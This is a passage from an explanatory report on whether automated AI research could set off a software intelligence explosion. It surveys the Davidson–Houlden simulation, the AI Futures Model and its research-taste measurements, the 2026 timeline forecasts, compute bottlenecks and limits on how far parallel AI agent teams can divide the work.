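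How much further software can improve before it reaches its limits is even more uncertain. Davidson and Houlden assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold gain, though it could be anywhere from a hundredfold to a millionfold.

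Davidson and Houlden then listed ways an AI could do better than a human brain. It can study for the equivalent of thousands of years, spend all that time on relevant material and learn from better explanations. Its designers can also avoid some biological constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain. Davidson and Houlden guessed that these advantages add a further factor of ten thousand to ten billion. In total, software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. This equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate of about one order of magnitude a year from software and computing together.

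The simulation picks values for these quantities at random from their ranges, along with a value for how much parallel researchers duplicate one another's work. It then simulates successive doublings of software, each of which reduces r by a fixed amount, until r reaches zero at the limit and progress stops. Davidson and Houlden repeated this many times and counted how often several years of normal AI progress happened within a year or within four months.

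They assumed that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress. Software must therefore improve at six times its recent rate to fit three years of normal progress into one year with computing held constant. The initial speed-up alone is at least sixfold in 60% of the draws. The table compares the simulation's results with what the chances would be if each run kept its starting speed, with no feedback or limit.

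| Amount of normal AI progress | Chance in the simulation | Chance at a constant starting speed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback makes almost no difference to the chances of rapid progress. Some runs speed up, but others slow down because r is below 1 or because software nears its limit. Davidson and Houlden's best-known results, roughly 60% and 20%, therefore depend mainly on how much faster research becomes on the day it is fully automated. The feedback matters much more over four months. It doubles the chance of three years' progress in that time, and ten years' progress never happens without it.

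The median values also produce only a weak hyperbola. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of software progress to thinking and half to computing for experiments, which reduces λ from 0.6 to 0.3. With β at 0.25, p is 1.05, and the second doubling takes 97% as long as the first. Because r soon falls below 1, the pace never rises more than about a third above its starting level. The first year would still bring several years of progress, but for most of that year the growth would be hard to distinguish from an exponential.

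Davidson and Houlden say these results should be trusted to one significant figure at most. They also ran a version in which AI's contribution builds up over five years. This version starts from today's less advanced software, so it has a higher r and more room for improvement, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. They do not expect 30 years of progress in a year under either version, because software would reach its limits first. Progress that fast would take a radically new kind of AI, which their simulation leaves out.

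## Smarter researchers: the AI Futures Model

Better software lets a company run more copies of its AI researchers. It can also produce researchers with better judgement, who choose more informative experiments and draw sounder conclusions from the results. Jones's equation has a term for the number of researchers but none for how good they are. A model that only counts researchers therefore leaves out the part of the feedback that Yudkowsky expected to matter most.

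Davidson and Houlden include ability by converting it into extra researchers. In effect, they count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of the workforce, which doubles their estimate of r. This lets them keep Jones's equation, but extra workers are a poor substitute for ability when everyone shares a fixed stock of chips. If better researchers learned twice as much from each experiment and so made progress twice as fast, a company would need ten times as many ordinary researchers to match them, using the λ of 0.3 from their median case. If experiments were the only limit on progress, no number of ordinary researchers would be enough.

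The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 to replace the models behind *AI 2027*. The model directly tracks research taste, which is the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Taste multiplies how much a company learns from each experiment, regardless of how many researchers it has.

### From coding to superintelligence

The central equation is a version of Jones's:

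dS/dt ∝ T × X × S^(1−β)

S is algorithmic efficiency, T is research taste and X is the rate at which the company runs experiments, which depends on coding work and chips. The exponent β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The model measures AI capability by effective compute, which is S multiplied by training compute. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at coding, which raises X, and at judging experiments, which raises T.

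In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. Faster coding gets experiments running sooner, but the experiments still need chips, so even unlimited coding would speed up research only by a fixed factor. The forecasters' 90% range for that factor was 2 to about 200.

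The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it finishes taking over coding, if automated coding speeds up research a lot, and if taste improves quickly as effective compute grows. In the model, a company's taste is the average over its remaining researchers. AI replaces the weakest people first, so the average rises slowly at first, then keeps pace with AI's taste once AI is better than everyone.

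The third stage ends with superintelligence, which the forecasters define as an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI first reaches a milestone they call TED-AI, for "top-expert-dominating AI", when it is at least as good as top human experts at nearly everything. By this stage, more coding hardly helps because chips for experiments are scarce, so progress depends on better research taste and more computing power. The third stage takes months in some simulations, but in others progress stops accelerating and superintelligence isn't reached until more chips are available.

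The model bases its numbers for taste on differences between people. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher does. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. AI moves up this scale by a fixed amount whenever effective compute doubles, and continues past the best human. At nine standard deviations above the median, it would get about 45 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, unless it was already close to the model's upper limit on taste. A survey with 12 responses gave some support for the pattern within the human range, but there is no evidence about what happens beyond that range.

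### The taste-only singularity

Suppose that AI does all the research, the company adds no chips, and more coding no longer helps. Better taste is then the only remaining source of feedback. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With computing power fixed, effective compute rises only through S, so T is proportional to S^m and the equation becomes

dS/dt ∝ S^m × S^(1−β) = S^(1+m−β).

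The growth exponent p is 1 + m − β. Growth is hyperbolic if m is larger than β, which means that each doubling of effective compute improves taste by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. The AI Futures Project calls this case a taste-only singularity. The condition is the same as the one for a growing workforce, with m in place of λ.

With Eli Lifland's median estimates, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. When efficiency doubles, researchers learn 19% more from each experiment, but the next doubling takes 24% more research, so it takes about 5% longer than the last. The AI Futures Project gives a figure of 20% because it counts doublings of the speed-up that AI brings to research. When taste is the only feedback, that speed-up doubles only when taste does, which takes about four doublings of efficiency, and four increases of 5% compound to about 20%. Both figures describe the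 same curve, with p slightly below 1 on either scale.

Modest changes in m or β would move the median case across the boundary. In 38% of simulations, successive doublings of the speed-up got shorter. In 17%, each took less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before, the typical ratio in the takeoff model that accompanied *AI 2027*. If the first doubling takes a year, a ratio of 0.7 makes research 64 times as fast within three years and leads to a singularity after 3.3 years. In the AI Futures Model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so the same 64-fold increase takes almost ten years if the first doubling again takes a year.

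The *AI 2027* takeoff model had a less direct basis for its ratio. Its builders listed milestones between a superhuman coder and superintelligence, and guessed how long human researchers alone would need to get from each to the next. They then shortened these times according to how much they expected AI at each milestone to speed up the work. They derived the ratio from the returns to research implied by their guess for the first gap. For the AI Futures Model, they instead looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures, and assumed taste would behave similarly. This method uses more data, but the other measures may be a poor guide to taste.

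A takeoff can also be fast without a taste-only singularity. The AI Futures Model lets a company keep adding chips, which the earlier takeoff model did not. In half of Lifland's simulations, AI went from automating coding to superintelligence within five years. His own median was two years and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's was a year and a half, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, manufacturing and the rest of the economy.

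### A simpler model without taste

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, many of them guesses. Thomas Kwa of METR found that a single one of them, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, Kwa reduced the model to eight parameters and left out both time horizons and taste:

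dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do 99% of tasks, each remaining one gets 100 times as much human attention. Research speeds up by much less, because it also depends on computing power. If α is 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, research becomes about 2.5 times as fast.

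The share f follows an S-curve that approaches 100% but never gets there. Near the top of the curve, 1/(1−f) grows in proportion to effective compute raised to a power v, so with labour and computing power held fixed, the growth exponent is

p = 1 + vα − β.

The product vα has the same role here as m in the taste-only condition. Under the ranges Kwa chose, vα is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so p is always below 1. The model therefore cannot produce a singularity unless the supply of chips or people itself accelerates.

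Even so, the model's median date for AI automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. In most simulations, algorithmic efficiency rises between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold by 2035, and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold. Growth in computing power contributes more to that output than growth in labour does. Kwa concluded that existing trends would probably produce extremely powerful AI in the 2030s, even if nobody fully automates coding or builds an AI with superhuman taste.

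The simpler model supports the case that large changes can happen without hyperbolic growth, but it is not evidence against a taste-only singularity, because it excludes the mechanism that would produce one. METR notes that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development far more efficient. Kwa also describes the parameter values as educated guesses, so the simpler model is easier to understand than the AI Futures Model but not much better grounded in data.

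### Measuring taste

When the AI Futures Model was published, its figure for how quickly AI's taste improves was a judgement based on other abilities. Several groups have since tried to measure taste directly. *TastyBench* (December 2025) was designed to measure how well AI systems can predict whether an approach will yield insights or improvements before anyone tries it. It used existing papers, so a system might do well by recognising work that had already become influential.

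Researchers at Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. An AI scores well if it prefers the same proposals as experienced safety researchers. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The benchmark is a reasonable test of whether AI has caught up with people, but it can't show how far AI has passed them, because an AI with better judgement than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

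The AI Futures Model instead needs an estimate of how much further a given amount of computing goes when a better researcher directs it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this in *TasteVal*, using eight new research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. They kept the tasks secret so that no AI could have seen the answers in training.

The AI under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in general terms, and a second AI, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The researcher then designs the next experiment. This separates taste from coding skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, spread over at most five days. To check whether splitting the work hurt performance, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and it performed about equally well.

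Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same AI coder. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each was first paid to spend between 4 and 16 hours reading up on the field. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If an AI needs 20 hours of computing to match a score that took the expert 40 hours of computing, its "compute multiplier" is 2.

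Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 AI systems released since 2023. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among leading systems, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since (interval 1.7 to 5 months).

The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. AI systems doubled their final score relative to the experts every 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent acceleration. Both trends can hold because progress on a task usually slows down. When the last 20 of the 40 hours add little to a score, a slightly better researcher can reach that score in half the time. The compute multiplier is the closer match to taste in the AI Futures Model. But extending a multiplier from a 40-hour contest to months-long research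 programmes is risky, because the quality of the final result may matter more there than how soon someone reaches an ordinary one.

The experiments also show what kind of taste AI has. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. Better runs mostly combined or adapted known methods. The human experts did not invent anything either, so this does not show that they were more creative. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to reveal such a difference. Humans were better at judging evidence. The strongest first measured how much results varied from run to run and then ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

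Real research seldom comes with a clear score, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. The multipliers of two systems, one older and one newer, fell by about half, though with only four tasks this could be chance. The similar falls suggest that messy tasks would lower the level of the trend more than its slope, but two systems are too few to establish this.

Another test asked AI systems to predict the results of experiments, a skill that would let researchers skip experiments with obvious outcomes. By autumn 2026, the systems had closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. At the current rate, they would close 90% of it in about October 2030. This trend is far slower than the three-month doubling.

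Jaffe and Sherburn put their main result into the AI Futures Model to see what it would mean for forecasts. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Under Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings, taste doubles for about every 8 points gained, but in TasteVal it had recently doubled every 4.6 points. With the faster rate, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In Cunningham and colleagues' economic model, the same rate would make algorithmic progress self-sustaining under most plausible assumptions, but only if AI directs all the research.

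Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. They assume that the trend since December 2025 will continue, that it would also hold for research on thousands of chips, and that the parts of taste TasteVal does not measure improve equally fast. The most important unmeasured part is deciding which problems are worth solving. TasteVal gives every researcher a fixed problem, but a company's research leaders have to choose one and often don't learn for months whether they chose well. This slow feedback gives AI much less practice at such choices.

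Taste may also be less general than the model assumes. Researchers learn from earlier experiments which new ones will be informative, and part of that knowledge goes out of date when the field moves on to new methods or larger systems. If AI's taste also goes out of date, AI would need a steady supply of new experiments to maintain it, so the feedback from taste would depend on chips. TasteVal's tasks are too short to test this.

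### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times during 2026. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model put the Automated Coder in late 2030, but he moved his own median to 2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. The table gives the forecasters' median dates after such adjustments.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
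|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April revision, explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), followed faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

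In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive that do not use time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates how much AI speeds up the company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their unaided speed. He thought that this gain was doubling every five months and would reach 19 times their unaided speed, making them 20 times as fast, when coding was fully automated. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

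The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that they might still have favoured their existing views without realising it.

The August update also changed the third stage. The AI Futures Project began to simulate training runs, because a better algorithm does not improve an AI system until the company trains one with it. This made takeoff somewhat slower. Because of early results from TasteVal, Lifland raised his estimates of how fast AI moves up the human range of taste and of the gap between median and top researchers, both of which make takeoff faster. Together these two changes raise m by about 16%. If his other estimates had stayed at their December medians, each doubling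 of the speed-up would take about 7% longer than the last, compared with 20% before. Kokotajlo kept his estimate of AI's progress in taste, since it was already higher.

The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had found in October that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used this finding to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

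All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. To get new dates from the model, they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. The median date came later when they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because this ruled out many of the steepest trajectories. Simpler extrapolations, including one based on taste, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

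Selecting simulations this way is sound if the model's structure is right and only its parameters were wrong. But an observation that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence that the structure is wrong. If it is, the few simulations that match the observation may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but could not reach a firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations do not depend on the full model, so 2027 is more credible than the February date.

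In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected to the forecast for TED-AI. Faster AI research at Anthropic is evidence about when AI will automate AI research, but the step from there to expertise in almost every field may depend on something else, such as collecting data from fields outside AI. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually point to that step, and METR's findings don't cover it. The objection does not affect the date for a superhuman AI researcher, but it is a strong reason to be less confident in the forecast for TED-AI. The model derives general ability from progress in AI research, and its builders describe the conversion as very rough.

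The forecasters have also used the model to estimate the effect of slowing AI development. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had postponed a training run, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The next day, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better algorithms, which would explain why the estimated effect is so small.

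Waiting periods have a larger effect in the model than the training delay, because they interrupt the feedback each time a better system appears instead of holding up a single system. Amodei proposed a law under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable AI system to improve future ones. Lifland estimated that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff.

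## When extra researchers stop helping: experiments and parallel work

In Jones's equation, a large enough workforce could reach any pace of research, even with a low λ. If research has a maximum pace, the feedback from a growing AI workforce stops once progress reaches it. The supply of computing for experiments might set a maximum, or the difficulty of dividing one project among millions of researchers might.

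### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If every idea needs one experiment, hiring another 100 researchers doesn't speed up progress, because they have to queue for the chips. Economists would call the researchers and chips complements in this case. But if the new researchers can redesign the experiments so that each needs half the computing, the company can run 200 a month on the same chips. The two are then substitutes, because the researchers' thinking has replaced some of the computing.

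Most cases lie somewhere between these. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use 2% more computing per researcher. The usual formula for research effort F, with computing K and researchers L counting equally, is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

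The table shows how many times as fast research becomes as the number of researchers, L, grows from 1 while K stays at 1, assuming the pace of research is proportional to F.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

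If the elasticity is below 1, the pace of progress has a ceiling, which can be low. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times the present pace. Epoch AI had cited a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about six times the present pace.

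Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the consequences for a company that has automated its research and has a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β, the same as in models that ignore compute. If σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by the researchers' share of the research input. This correction lowered Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r below 1. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches its ceiling and p falls towards 1 − β. Growth could then stay hyperbolic only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed team of people could have set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

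### What AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the budgets of four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They compared changes in computing per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of computing.

The first of two estimates treats research as a combination of staff and raw computing, and gives a σ of 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. The second replaces raw computing with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, assuming that experiments grow in size in step with the company's training runs. It gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

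The same purchases can imply a σ above or below 1, as an example with invented numbers shows. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 100 times as much computing per researcher, σ is 2, because 100 is 10 squared. But if the largest training runs have meanwhile grown 1,000-fold, a near-frontier experiment costs 100 times as much relative to wages as before, and each researcher gets a tenth as many. A 100-fold change in relative price has then produced only a tenfold change in experiments per researcher, so σ is 0.5. Which σ applies depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

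Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, which in fact changed completely. The second has seriously flawed data. The only available figure for how companies split their computing was a report that in 2024 OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

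The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of computing is calculated another way, which is below 1 and so implies a ceiling. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check. The study has fewer than 30 yearly observations from four companies, so its results are tentative.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

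One way to find out whether experiments must grow is to check how large an experiment would have revealed past discoveries. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much computing each improvement saved. Most saved less than half the computing. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, and adding published estimates for those the team could not test still gave a total gain of less than 100 times.

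Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that are worth more in larger training runs. The biggest is the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. In the experiments, transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending this trend to 2023 training runs gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data gives a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

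This weakens the case for an explosion on fixed hardware because it supports the worry that estimates of r include gains that depended on growth in computing. Some of the measured progress came from companies running the same transformer at ever larger scale. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer.

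Small experiments may also miss the best ideas. An algorithm could look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test and still be a large improvement at the frontier. Small experiments have already misled people about how to balance model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that companies put most of their extra computing into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that data should grow as fast as model size, and later work traced the mistake partly to the small models in the original study.

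But Gundlach and colleagues also give some reason for optimism about small experiments. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, yet they could still see the transformer's advantage over the LSTM growing with size. Researchers who test an idea at several small scales can therefore sometimes tell that it will matter more at a large one. However, slight errors in the measured trend become large errors after a long extrapolation, and the factor of 352 is itself such an extrapolation.

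### Getting by with the same chips

Forethought argues that computing limits AI research less than economic estimates of how easily labour can replace capital suggest. Those estimates usually come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because businesses find new methods that suit whatever has become plentiful. AIs that think quickly might reorganise their research in this way within days or weeks.

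When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can also run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability with the same computing power. Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are those near the frontier, and that their number stays fixed. Forethought replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This reply is weaker if much of that progress came from using the transformer at larger scale, because it could then have continued even while new discoveries became rarer.

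Choosing experiments better also saves computing. In TasteVal, the best AI system matched the scores of human experts with less than half the computing, direct evidence that judgement can replace some computing. Researchers can also stop unpromising runs early, or look for improvements that need no large experiments, such as better tools for an existing model. A chip shortage would stop progress only if it blocked all of these routes.

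Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which means σ is between 0.83 and 1. As the table shows, the difference hardly matters when the workforce is ten times as large, but when it is 1,000 times as large, the speed-up is tenfold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if ρ is 0. A limit of this kind would not affect the start of an explosion but would flatten it later. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

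Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on computing as mixed and ask for more data. Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiments would supply some. Their test with random computing budgets would measure σ without relying on prices. If people with a tenth of the usual budget made nearly as much progress, computing would be easy to replace. Another set of experiments would test how well algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones, which bears on the choice between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. A third would vary algorithms and training data separately, because an explosion is less likely if most past gains came from better data.

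Testing an algorithm at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. Experiments that randomly assign budgets would probably vary them by only a factor of ten or so, so predicting the effect of a workforce thousands of times larger would still require a long extrapolation. A cheaper step would be for companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, as Cunningham and colleagues request. Those figures would at least replace the assumption that the ratio was always one to three.

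### Dividing the work

Even if chips are plentiful, research doesn't scale like manufacturing. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make twice as many robots by doing everything twice, but making the same discovery twice adds nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that extra researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

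Jones's λ allows for some duplication, but every doubling of the workforce still raises the pace of research by the same percentage. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks this cannot hold without limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements. A good simulator might let them test many changes at once, and Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research depends only on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel.

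Two features of AI research make such a ceiling plausible. Some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. Separate discoveries can also lose part of their value when combined. Gundlach and colleagues measured savings from individual improvements that would multiply to 21.7, but they found a total of 7.9 when they used all the improvements together.

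Trammell distinguishes three cases by how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the ceiling makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, the explosion still happens but is slower. If it rises only fast enough to offset that difficulty, growth is exponential.

Jones's equation can be used to quantify these cases. Suppose the largest workforce that can cooperate usefully is proportional to A^s, where A is software efficiency. The growth exponent is then 1 + sλ − β while this limit applies. The table uses λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and a first doubling time of six months.

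| Rise in the ceiling when efficiency doubles | Growth exponent p | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 74% | 1.08 | 3.9 years | 9.3 years |
| 59% | 1 | 5 years | infinite |

All three rows have an r of 1.5. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks past research usually ran short of researchers before it reached the ceiling, so historical data are little help in estimating the ceiling.

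The main reply is that AI systems should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, read the same code and experiment logs, and begin work without years of training. Trammell agrees that automation could cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together, but points out that this number would still have a limit.

A one-time jump could still matter a great deal. If the ceiling in the last row of the table starts at ten times the size of the AI workforce, software efficiency has to rise about 1,000-fold before the workforce reaches it. Until then, growth follows the first row. Growth becomes exponential after about three years, when efficiency is doubling every six weeks. On these assumptions, the ceiling removes the singularity, but progress is still fast. If the first automated workforce is already larger than anyone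 can coordinate, however, the ceiling applies from the first day.

Identical copies also tend to share the same biases, so a million of them may think of the same few ideas. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. His ceiling limits only the number of useful researchers, so it does not stop gains from better research taste.

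### Tests with growing teams of agents

Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling on parallel work by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. One candidate is the competition to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. The results would show when extra agents begin to duplicate work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point. Fixing the time separates the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of a long project.

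Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested a design close to this one, with up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, most of them in computing. Each agent ran a fairly small model for 12 hours. On the four tasks where they tried very large teams with a shared message board, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten, with only the best result counting, beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. The ten teams also beat 100 agents each working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. Appointing one agent as manager made the teams of ten perform worse.

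Wang and colleagues explain the gains from separate attempts with a simple formula. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation d, the best of N attempts is expected to score about

μ + d√(2 ln N).

The second term grows extremely slowly. The best of 100 attempts is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only 4.9 above it. A huge workforce that only makes independent attempts would therefore gain little. Cooperation raises the mean, but in these tests the gains stopped somewhere below 100 agents.

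Another of their results suggests that working in parallel can still be better than working for longer. On one machine learning task, extending an agent's run from 6 hours to 12 raised the average score by 0.7 points, from 52.0 to 52.7. Spending the extra 6 hours on a second agent instead raised it by 5.4 points.

On work that splits easily, adding agents has kept helping in much larger groups. *Agensh* (2026) set agents to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. After six hours, one agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents' version passed 51%, and 1,024 agents' version passed 55%. These scores are hard to convert into a pace of progress because the last tests may be the hardest, so the time taken to reach a fixed score is a better guide. Eight agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check, and 128 agents had passed 30% by the 30-minute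 check. Sixteen times as many agents were very roughly three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. But rebuilding a known program involves far fewer dead ends than research does.

Results on training small language models, which are closest to Trammell's proposal, conflict. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did no better than one at improving nanochat, a small language model similar to NanoGPT, although they helped on three other tasks. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports an improvement on the same kind of problem from agents that formed three teams, one each for the model's design, training schedule and optimiser. How a small group is organised may therefore matter more than its size.

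A lack of new ideas could also make extra agents redundant. Prime Intellect ran agents on NanoGPT and found that they were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but struggled to think of new ones and needed new records set by humans to keep improving. More agents of this kind would mostly try variations on known methods faster.

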